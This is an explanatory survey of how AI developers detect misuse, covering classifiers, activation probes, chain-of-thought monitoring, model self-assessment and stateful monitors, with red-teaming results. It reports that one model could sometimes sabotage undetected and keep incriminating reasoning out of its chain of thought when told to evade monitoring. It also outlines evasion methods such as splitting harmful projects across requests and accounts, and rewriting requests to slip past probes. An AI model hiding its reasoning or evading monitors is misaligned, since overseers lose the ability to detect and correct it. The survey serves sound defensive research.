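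Each of these figures includes correct refusals, so none is a false-positive rate. But if only 1 in 100,000 requests were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 98% of the production system's refusals would be mistakes.

Setting a threshold in advance is also hard. Anthropic calibrated the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the public WildChat collection. On Anthropic's own traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

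### Anthropic's safeguards in late 2026

The tests above covered only CBRN weapons, but Anthropic has since applied the same design to cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it flags as related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then decides, in combination with the probe's verdict, whether to block the conversation. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks that an AI agent carries out step by step, because it sees these as the main route to widespread abuse.

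The rules about what classifiers block have changed more than the way classifiers work. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. Anthropic accepts that this rule blocks the defenders who also need to examine compiled programs. Even with the new permission, it expected Fable 5.1's classifiers to raise more false alarms than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

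On most interfaces, a flagged cybersecurity request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports that the classifiers consistently triggered across its tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 scored almost exactly the same as Opus 4.8. The fallback therefore limits an attacker to what the weaker model can and will do.

Outside testers had limited success against these safeguards:

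- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did end up with one, but a less capable second model had supplied critical parts.
- 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
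- Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. It got useful information on two of the second group and none of the first.

Seventy-four hours is far less than the 1,736 that testers spent on the CBRN system, and Anthropic describes jailbreaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible".

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind earlier US export controls in over 99% of attempts. Retraining ought to achieve a high catch rate for a known technique, but that rate is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has reported yet.

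Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, still falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology in most Claude applications, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Developers who use the model through the API have to set up the fallback themselves. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring.

A great deal now depends on the classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos, the version for vetted organisations, share the same underlying model. A universal jailbreak for Fable's safeguards would therefore give an ordinary user much of what Anthropic reserves for those organisations.

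### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI arranges its safeguards similarly. *Path to Astra* (2026), its announcement about GPT-6 Astra, lists three layers against cyber misuse: the model's own refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection that runs afterwards and can lead to action against attackers. With the previous generation, GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

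OpenAI's 2025 systems also used a cascade, as Cunningham and colleagues describe. A fast first classifier checked only whether the content was about a high-risk topic such as biology, and a more compute-intensive one then judged the content it passed on. The first stage of Anthropic's CBRN system screened for jailbreak attempts instead. A topic filter is simpler to build and does not need to recognise specific jailbreak techniques, but it also escalates harmless content such as biology homework. The probe in Fable 5.1 seems to have moved towards OpenAI's approach, as it escalates traffic related to cybersecurity.

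For Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself. On a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests and the monitors consider more context. The announcement gives no catch rate or false-positive rate for the classifiers, so it is hard to tell how much they add to the refusals.

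OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the jailbreak tests in more detail, again for the model without its production classifiers. Half the prompts in one fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, to test whether Astra's resistance generalises beyond one attacker.

A harder test uses adaptive attackers that read Astra's replies and adjust over several turns. OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if all n fail. This is much stricter than averaging across attempts. A model that resisted each attempt 99% of the time would resist all of 100 independent attempts only about 37% of the time. Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on this measure.

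Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also aims at cheaper monitoring through activation probes.

### Checking the model's written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of thought, a text in which they plan before they answer. A monitor can read this text as well as the prompt and the answer, and it could reveal what a harmless-looking step is for.

OpenAI monitors Astra's chain of thought mainly to catch the model overstepping its instructions. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. This covers all external use of Astra with tools. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, the system may ask the user to review the action, while tasks run through the API stop. Because OpenAI designed the monitoring for this purpose, its results do not show how well a similar monitor would catch users whose instructions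 are themselves harmful.

Checking a model's chain of thought for signs of misuse should be feasible, since a model that helps with an attack will often write about the attack there. But this works only if the model writes down what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring in tests, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

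OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide. This is somewhat reassuring about models acting on their own, but less so about misuse, because a hostile user could give the same instruction. Anthropic likewise found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Although a chain of thought that mentions an attack is a good reason to investigate, the absence of any suspicious content is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

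### Asking the model to assess the conversation

Anthropic also has the model review its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

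This takes little extra compute because the model has just processed the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory. The model only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens. The quality of the assessment should also rise with each new model, since the same model has the conversation and assesses it.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these rates are measured against the stronger classifier's verdicts, they do not reflect harmful conversations that both missed. A prompt that misleads Claude into helping may also mislead it when it judges the result.

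A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking. Even for review, it would produce about 100,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations, which is why the priority score matters. But self-assessment runs after the answer, so it does not have to make immediate decisions. Anthropic uses it to find misuse and to improve its other classifiers. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 it has revealed large-scale misuse that no other method had identified.

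## What can a monitor learn from a model's internal activations?

Self-assessment relies on what a model writes about a conversation. An activation probe reads the numbers that the model computes before it writes anything.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. A token's activations depend on that token and the tokens before it, so the activations at the end of a question can reflect what the whole question is about.

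To build a probe, a developer runs labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations through the model and records the activations. The developer then fits a formula that predicts the label from them. The model itself does not change. The simplest version is the linear probe:

zₜ = w · hₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

Here hₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds the products and b to get a raw score, zₜ. The second formula converts this score into an estimate between 0 and 1. For example, if the activations are 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1, the raw score is 1.5 and the estimate is about 0.82.

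A probe learns which differences in activations are associated with harm, so its developer needs harmful examples and has to decide in advance what to look for. A Mahalanobis detector can use the same activations, but it measures only how far they lie from normal. Developers can also use sparse autoencoders to search activations for patterns without labelled examples.

The developer also has to choose which layers to read. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's probe for CBRN weapons read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and about 1.4% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts succeeded against it. More attempts succeeded against probes that read fewer layers.

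### Averaging over neighbouring tokens

A probe scores every token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one decision. As with perplexity, averaging over the whole text can hide a short suspicious passage. If 20 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average is about 0.06, so the prompt looks harmless.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested probes on prompts about biological weapons. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier they tried, which cost 0.6% as much to run as the guarded model. They then replaced the overall average with a moving one:

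EMAₜ = 0.5 · pₜ + 0.5 · EMAₜ₋₁

The monitor uses the highest value this average reaches. In our example, it climbs to about 0.9 during the 20 suspicious tokens, however long the prompt is. With this change, the probe performed about as well as a text classifier 2% the size of the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also averages during training. It replaces each raw score with the mean of the last M raw scores:

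z̄ₜ = (1/M) · (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁)

With M = 16, a single token with an unusually high score contributes only a sixteenth of its score to the result. Truly harmful text should score highly over many tokens in a row, so averaging lowers its score only slightly. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. In live use, Anthropic switches to a moving average because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

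A monitor can also add a question at the end of the prompt, asking the model whether the text is harmful, and read the activations only there. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the moving average, but they estimated that it takes roughly 3% of the model's computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a way to ask the question using a temporary copy of the model's stored state, so that the conversation can continue without the question.

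### Two messages that begin the same way

Training a probe for live use is difficult because the labels usually describe whole exchanges, while the probe has to score unfinished ones. For example, a message that begins "My neighbour leaves for work at eight, so when should I" could end with "water her plants?" or "break into her house?", so a label for the whole message may not fit its opening words.

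The model computes activations only from the text so far, so they are identical in both messages up to the word "I", and the probe has to give both beginnings the same scores. But one message is labelled 0 and the other 1. If the two kinds of message are equally common, ordinary training minimises its penalty by teaching the probe to score the shared beginning 0.5, even though that beginning is harmless.

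Anthropic's solution was to give more weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most likely harmful:

L = Σₜ aₜ · BCE(y, pₜ)

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, as in the training of the output classifiers, and pₜ now comes from the averaged score z̄ₜ. The weights aₜ add up to 1 within each exchange, and the constant τ controls how strongly they favour the highest scores.

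Suppose the harmful message has ten harmless tokens with a score of −3, followed by ten harmful tokens with a score of 3, and τ = 1. With equal weights, the penalty is about 1.55, and nearly all of it comes from the early tokens, which the probe correctly scored as harmless. With the new weights, the early tokens together receive about 0.2% of the weight, and the penalty falls to 0.06. Training then puts almost no pressure on the probe to raise its score before anything harmful appears.

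The same weights penalise false alarms heavily. If a harmless message has 19 tokens with a score of −3 and one with a score of 3, the penalty rises from 0.20 with equal weights to 2.9. This suits live monitoring, where one high score can end an answer. In Anthropic's tests, averaging and weighting each improved on a plain probe. Using both worked best, and also outperformed the running maximum from the 2025 classifiers.

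A developer can also address the problem by changing the training labels. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI divided long AI-agent sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label each chunk. They compared probes trained on these labels with probes trained on one label per session, using the part of the ROC curve with false-positive rates below 10%. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Chunk labels raised the score for locating harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90. Session labels were slightly better for detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.96 compared with 0.95.

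### What a probe costs

Anthropic estimates that a linear probe needs 377,000 operations per token. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, and the model in that estimate has 46 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each, so the total is 2 × 46 × 4,096. A small separate classifier needs 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Running a probe on live traffic still takes some engineering. Alfano and colleagues served Beam, their company's model, on four processors and held back each token until its probe score arrived. When the probe shared one of those processors, output with 64 simultaneous users fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware.

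*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) reports that most tools for reading activations suit offline research and do not run inside the software that serves live traffic. It presents an open-source library for reading activations there. An operator can run a probe inline, where it can stop an answer before the next token, or alongside the model, where it adds no delay but may raise the alarm too late. With an inline probe, the operator also has to decide whether to let an answer continue if the probe does not respond in time.

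### Why probes and text classifiers work well together

Anthropic's finding that its probe and text classifier tend to make different mistakes comes from a test on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming. The researchers ranked the jailbreak attempts by each monitor's score and compared the rankings. The probe's ranking agreed less with a small text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though all three monitors had learned from similar data.

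Combining the probe with the small classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, well below either alone. Combining two text classifiers helped only modestly. A plausible reason is that two text classifiers process text in similar ways, while the probe uses the internal activations of the much larger guarded model.

The researchers chose each monitor's weight on the same data they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it, though equal weights did nearly as well. A bigger concern is that the people who wrote these attacks were not trying to beat this combination. Monitors that make different mistakes on existing attacks may make the same mistake on an attack designed to beat both.

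Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had seen signs of the same effect in 2025. Using a moving-average probe as the first stage of a cascade cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The cascade sometimes outperformed its second stage alone, probably because the probe cleared harmless prompts that the larger classifier would have flagged. But they had not tested their probes against adaptive attackers, and the red-teaming prompts in their test set came from people attacking other Claude models.

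### Detecting conversations where a lot is at stake

Probes can also target more than misuse. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tried to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to significant harm. These include hostile requests and a worried patient's questions about symptoms.

The probes read one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They were trained on synthetic conversations and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and real chatbot prompts. Their average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to that of text monitors based on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation.

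The results were weaker at a strict threshold with a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. They suggested using probes as a first filter with a much higher false-positive rate.

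Single words caused some errors. The probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Adding labelled training examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance considerably. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more, the probe outperformed the best text monitor that relied on prompting alone. However, McKenzie and colleagues did not give the text monitors the same extra training, so the comparison was uneven.

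### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed account of how probes cope with changing inputs. They describe probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because an attacker's request can look much like a defender's, and both can look like ordinary programming.

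Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts that contained large amounts of code and sometimes a harmful request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long prompts that contained a harmful request.

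An attention probe, which learns to give more weight to relevant tokens, still missed 88%. It has a milder form of the same difficulty. If a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains 50 suspicious ones, each with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they still make up only about 5% of the total weight.

Instead of averaging, one of the new designs, MultiMax, scores each token in several separately learned ways and adds together the highest score from each way. Extra harmless text can no longer dilute a high score but, as with the running maximum, longer texts cause more false alarms. One MultiMax probe flagged 8% of harmless long prompts.

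The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, calculates a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average:

score = maxₜ ( Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ )

Here vⱼ is token j's score, αⱼ is its learned weight, and the sums cover the ten tokens ending at t. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them. It produced about 2,500 designs, and the two they tested further also relied on maximums.

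| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Red-teaming attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, overall average | 99% | 0.5% | 11% | 48% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 2% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 10% | 43% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 1.2% | 7% | 36% |
| Selected probe | 3% | 1.2% | 7% | 42% |
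| AlphaEvolve's final design | 5% | 1.7% | 5% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 6% | 0.7% | 14% | 21% |

The selected probe solved most of the long-input problem without any long training examples. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

Red-teaming, in which a language model rewrote harmful requests to get them past the monitor, remained a serious weakness. A second check confirmed that Gemini's answers were at least as harmful as those of a version without safety training. The selected probe missed 42% of these attacks. The moving-average probe missed far fewer, but mainly because it flagged so much, including 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

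Even the 42% may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Kramár and colleagues first built an attacker that learned from its failures over several turns. They found that repeating the first attempt worked at least as well, so their final test used a single rewrite of each request. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well an attacker could do by studying a particular probe. They state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

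The overall comparison of monitors used a weighted error rate that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. The selected probe's error was 2.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe for most prompts and Flash for the 8% where the probe's output was least certain gave a lower error than either monitor alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the exact ranking is doubtful.

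Google has since deployed probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment. The error rates above come from research test sets rather than from the deployed probes.

### Following an agent through a long session

Alfano and colleagues trained their November 2026 probe on a much larger dataset of over a million labelled chunks from AI-agent sessions. The probe carries a running summary from token to token, so each score can reflect earlier messages as well as the current one.

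The thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text monitor. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks (10.8% compared with 7.2%), which explains part of the gap. For whole sessions, the two had similar detection rates, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe's main advantage was therefore in locating the harm within a session, which matters if the operator wants to stop one action and let the rest of the session continue.

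In 28% of harmful sessions, the first alarm came after the first harmful chunk, and in another 6% there was no alarm.

Text monitors did better in two other tests. On single requests about cybersecurity, they caught more at low false-positive rates. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3, a text monitor, flagged 0.03%, although the text monitors scored each session as a whole while the probe had to score every token.

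Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. If attacks that the probe flagged by the end of the answer are counted as blocked, the attack success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so this measures how well the probe recognises existing attacks. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

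### Harmful topics and harmful purposes

A probe may respond to the subject of a request more than to its purpose. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests about the same subjects, such as a request to spread malicious software and one to analyse it after an attack. Probes that separated ordinary harmful and harmless requests well separated these very poorly. At its original threshold, the probe for a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Raising the threshold would block fewer of them but let more harmful requests through, because the scores of the two groups overlapped.

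An average false-positive rate can also understate how often a probe flags scientists' harmless requests. Anthropic set its probe and its text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, yet the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. In Anthropic's production system, a second classifier can clear some of these requests, which is a good reason not to let the probe block requests by itself.

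*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. As with text monitors, a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. Similarly, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions but 6.9% of harmless sessions from real use at the same thresholds.

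Typos can also disturb a probe. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), a typo causes a large change in the activations at the affected word, and the change fades quickly over the words that follow. This is a particular problem for probes that read only one position, and is another reason to combine scores from several tokens.

Probes seem to remain useful after a model is updated. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, which covered four model families, probes trained on a base model ranked harmful and harmless requests about as well on two later versions of it, even though the direction in the activations that indicated harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees. An operator may therefore not need to train a new probe after every update, although the threshold still needs checking.

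### Who can use a probe

Running a probe requires access to a model's activations. The developer and anyone who hosts an open-weight model have this access, but a company that uses a commercial model through an API generally does not. Such a company has to rely on the developer's probes or run its own text classifier. An adaptive attacker can also manipulate activations to get past a probe, which is why McKenzie and colleagues consider it risky to base critical safety decisions on a single probe.

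## How can attacks spread over many requests be noticed?

The classifiers and probes described so far mostly judge one conversation at a time, so they can miss an attack that is visible only across many requests.

Some attackers send thousands of slightly different messages and keep whichever changes seem to help. A classifier may block nearly all of these messages, but the attacker may need only one to succeed, and the classifier classifies each message without taking earlier attempts into account.

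Other attackers divide a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each stage of recruitment. Many honest applicants also ask for help with cover letters and interviews, so no classifier can tell from a cover letter alone that the applicant's identity is false.

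Splitting a harmful project into smaller tasks can also make a model more likely to help with it. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tried two harmful projects on nine language models. The average attack success rate was 18.7% when they asked for everything in one message, 26% when they spread the tasks over one conversation, and 37.4% when each task had its own conversation. For two of the models, splitting the project made little difference.

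A stateful monitor uses information about earlier requests as well as the current one:

decisionₜ = C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current request, S is the stored information (the state), C is the rule for flagging a request, and U is the rule for updating the state afterwards. Designs differ mainly in what they store, how long they store it, and whether each account has its own state or all accounts share one.

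### Looking for near-identical images

Researchers first built stateful monitors for image classifiers. A black-box attacker often changes a picture slightly, sees how the classifier labels it, and repeats this thousands of times. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for this search instead of trying to recognise the finished adversarial example. Their monitor works as follows:

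1. A neural network called an encoder converts each image into a short list of numbers. Its training gives similar-looking images similar lists, so rotating a picture slightly changes its list very little.
2. The monitor stores the lists from each account for a limited time.
3. When a new image x arrives, the monitor finds the k stored images closest to it and calculates their average distance from it.
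4. If the average is below a threshold, the monitor flags the image and the operator can ban the account.

With E for the encoder and x₁ to xₖ for the closest stored images, the average distance is

d(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖

The threshold was low enough that only 0.1% of the training images would be flagged if they arrived in random order. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also suggested waiting for a random number of further requests before banning an attacker, so that the attacker could not tell which request had triggered the detection.

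One measure of the monitor's success is the number of accounts an attacker would need. Each ban forces the attacker to open another account, which might require a new phone number or credit card. The monitor cannot detect someone who prepares the attack on a similar model elsewhere and submits only the finished image.

An attacker with many accounts can continue on one account where another left off. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compared each new image with recent images from all accounts. Doing this directly would be far too slow, since comparing one large photograph with a million others took 23 minutes on a server. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead:

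1. It rounds the colour values in the image to a coarser scale, which removes many tiny changes.
2. It puts the values in a row and slides a window, usually 20 values wide, along them. A one-way hash function turns each window into a number that nobody can easily convert back. The 50 highest numbers form the fingerprint.
3. It flags the image if its fingerprint shares more than T numbers with any stored fingerprint.

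The 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 photograph give 3,053 overlapping windows. Changing one value affects at most 20 of them, so two nearly identical photographs usually have nearly identical fingerprints. The hash function also uses a secret random value, so an attacker cannot work out which windows the fingerprint will include.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks that typically needed thousands of requests. It usually raised its first alarm within six requests, although it needed just under 40 on average for one attack. It flagged more than 90% of the requests in the other four attacks. The 2019 monitor flagged less than 2%, partly because it cleared its memory after each alarm.

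Blacklight rejects every flagged request instead of banning the account. This reduced the attack success rate to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% for the older monitor. It also makes a false alarm less harmful, because an honest user loses one answer but keeps the account.

### When honest users send similar images

Honest users do not send images in random order, so the 0.1% figure may be too optimistic. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which can look so alike that a similarity detector flags them.

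Raising Blacklight's threshold T would reduce these false alarms but also let more attack images through. As an illustration, suppose two camera stills share 60% of their hashes and two of an attacker's images share 75%. If we treat each fingerprint as a random sample of 50 hashes, the chances of a match are roughly:

| Shared hashes needed for an alarm | Two camera stills | Two attack images |
|---|---|---|
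| More than 25 of 50 | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| More than 40 of 50 | 0.1% | 16% |

With the stricter threshold, the monitor would probably still detect a long attack eventually, but it would not reject most of the requests.

Comparing each image with everyone else's also makes accidental matches more likely. If two unrelated images matched one time in a million, an image compared with a million others would cause a false alarm 63% of the time. Blacklight can work at this scale because unrelated photographs share hardly any hashes.

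Better tuning cannot entirely remove the trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false positives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of encoders and relates them to the false-positive rate.

### Claims of complete robustness

By 2023, researchers had defeated Blacklight and several other stateful detectors with an attack designed for them. The designers of three newer detectors then claimed that this attack never succeeded against theirs. In 2026, Ali, Azad and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could defeat all three (*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*). AdvQDet resisted these attacks best, but 39% still succeeded against it within the limit on image changes that its designers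 had used.

The original tests were part of the problem because they did not account for the detectors' limited memory. One of the detectors, QPA, clears its records every 24 hours. Its designers estimated that an attacker would still need 333 days on average, but they had not tested it against repeated fresh attacks. Ali and colleagues recommend that all such tests include these attacks.

They also recommend reporting false positives, which AdvQDet's designers had not done. When AdvQDet flags an image, it returns the label it gave to the most similar stored image. An honest user whose image is flagged by mistake could therefore get a wrong label without knowing it. One encouraging result was that randomly cropping and resizing images before classification reduced attack success rates by up to 26.5%.

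### Why language models need monitoring across requests

Similarity is a weaker clue in text than in images, because attackers can reword their requests freely and honest people often send similar requests, for example when a whole class has the same homework. A chatbot monitor therefore has to check both whether requests are similar and whether, as a group, they are harmful.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had defeated leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it needed hundreds of thousands of requests and raised many flags. UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would solve the problem, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across traffic.

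The simplest method is to count the flags on each account. UK AISI's testers used accounts exempt from bans, but the institute notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If an attack raised 100,000 flags and the operator banned each account after ten, the attacker would need 10,000 accounts. That would stop most individuals, but perhaps not a well-funded organisation.

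Counting flags does little against a divided project, because the individual tasks may never raise one.

### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

Testing whether a monitor notices attacks split over many requests requires questions that free models can't answer, because otherwise an attacker gains little by tricking a better model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues started with 4,800 harmful questions written by GPT-4.1. They kept those on which several strong models agreed about the answer, then those that safety-trained Claude models refused, then those that weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, but an attacker who split them over several requests got 50.6% right.

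A guard model that classified each message separately could hardly detect the parts of these divided questions; its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the examples raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89. The task was hard partly because the harmless messages covered similar subjects.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues then looked at each user's history. They kept the 30 messages with the highest suspicion scores, however old, and asked a language model to judge them together. A monitor that read only the last 100 or so messages would be easy to defeat, because a run of harmless messages would push the harmful ones out. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small guard model. This suggests that the judge has to be capable enough to see how the messages fit together.

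Large numbers of harmless messages still caused many false alarms. One likely reason is that anyone who uses a chatbot long enough will send some messages that look suspicious. If the guard model wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, an honest user who sends 400 messages will have about 20 flagged, enough to fill two-thirds of the stored list.

### Recording what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, tracks what the model has produced for each user, regardless of the user's stated reasons. Experts first list the components of each kind of attack. For a phishing attack, the list might include a form that collects passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each conversation, a language model checks which components the answers contained, and Magnet adds them to the user's record. It flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of the components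 on any list.

An attacker gains little by padding the history, because repeated requests add nothing to the record and earlier entries stay there after harmless conversations. In a test with 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each conversation separately.

Magnet's false alarms need more attention because attacks were far more common in the test than they would be in practice. Its published scores imply that about 95% of its alarms in the test were correct. If half the scenarios were attacks, the false-positive rate was roughly 3.6%. At that rate, if one user in 1,000 were assembling an attack, only about 2% of flagged users would be doing so. A record that only grows may also be unfair to long-term customers, since a web developer could easily build a login form one year and an email template the next.

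Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. The test covered just two kinds of harm and assumed that each attacker used one account.

### Comparing conversations from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dealt with attackers who use several accounts. Their monitor handles each request in four steps:

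1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The monitor uses a text embedding to add the conversation to the existing group closest in meaning, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries and discards duplicates.
4. If the request looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse, or if the group's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

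Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses requests that score above 0.8, and a group is reviewed if its three highest scores add up to more than 1. Three accounts that each score 0.4 would pass the ordinary monitor, but their total of 1.2 would lead to a review.

The monitor compares each request with the centres of the groups, which is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Few requests need the final review, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

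For the test, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had AI agents attempt 50 cybersecurity tasks, with each task divided among multiple accounts. They mixed these conversations into harmless traffic from coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
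| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

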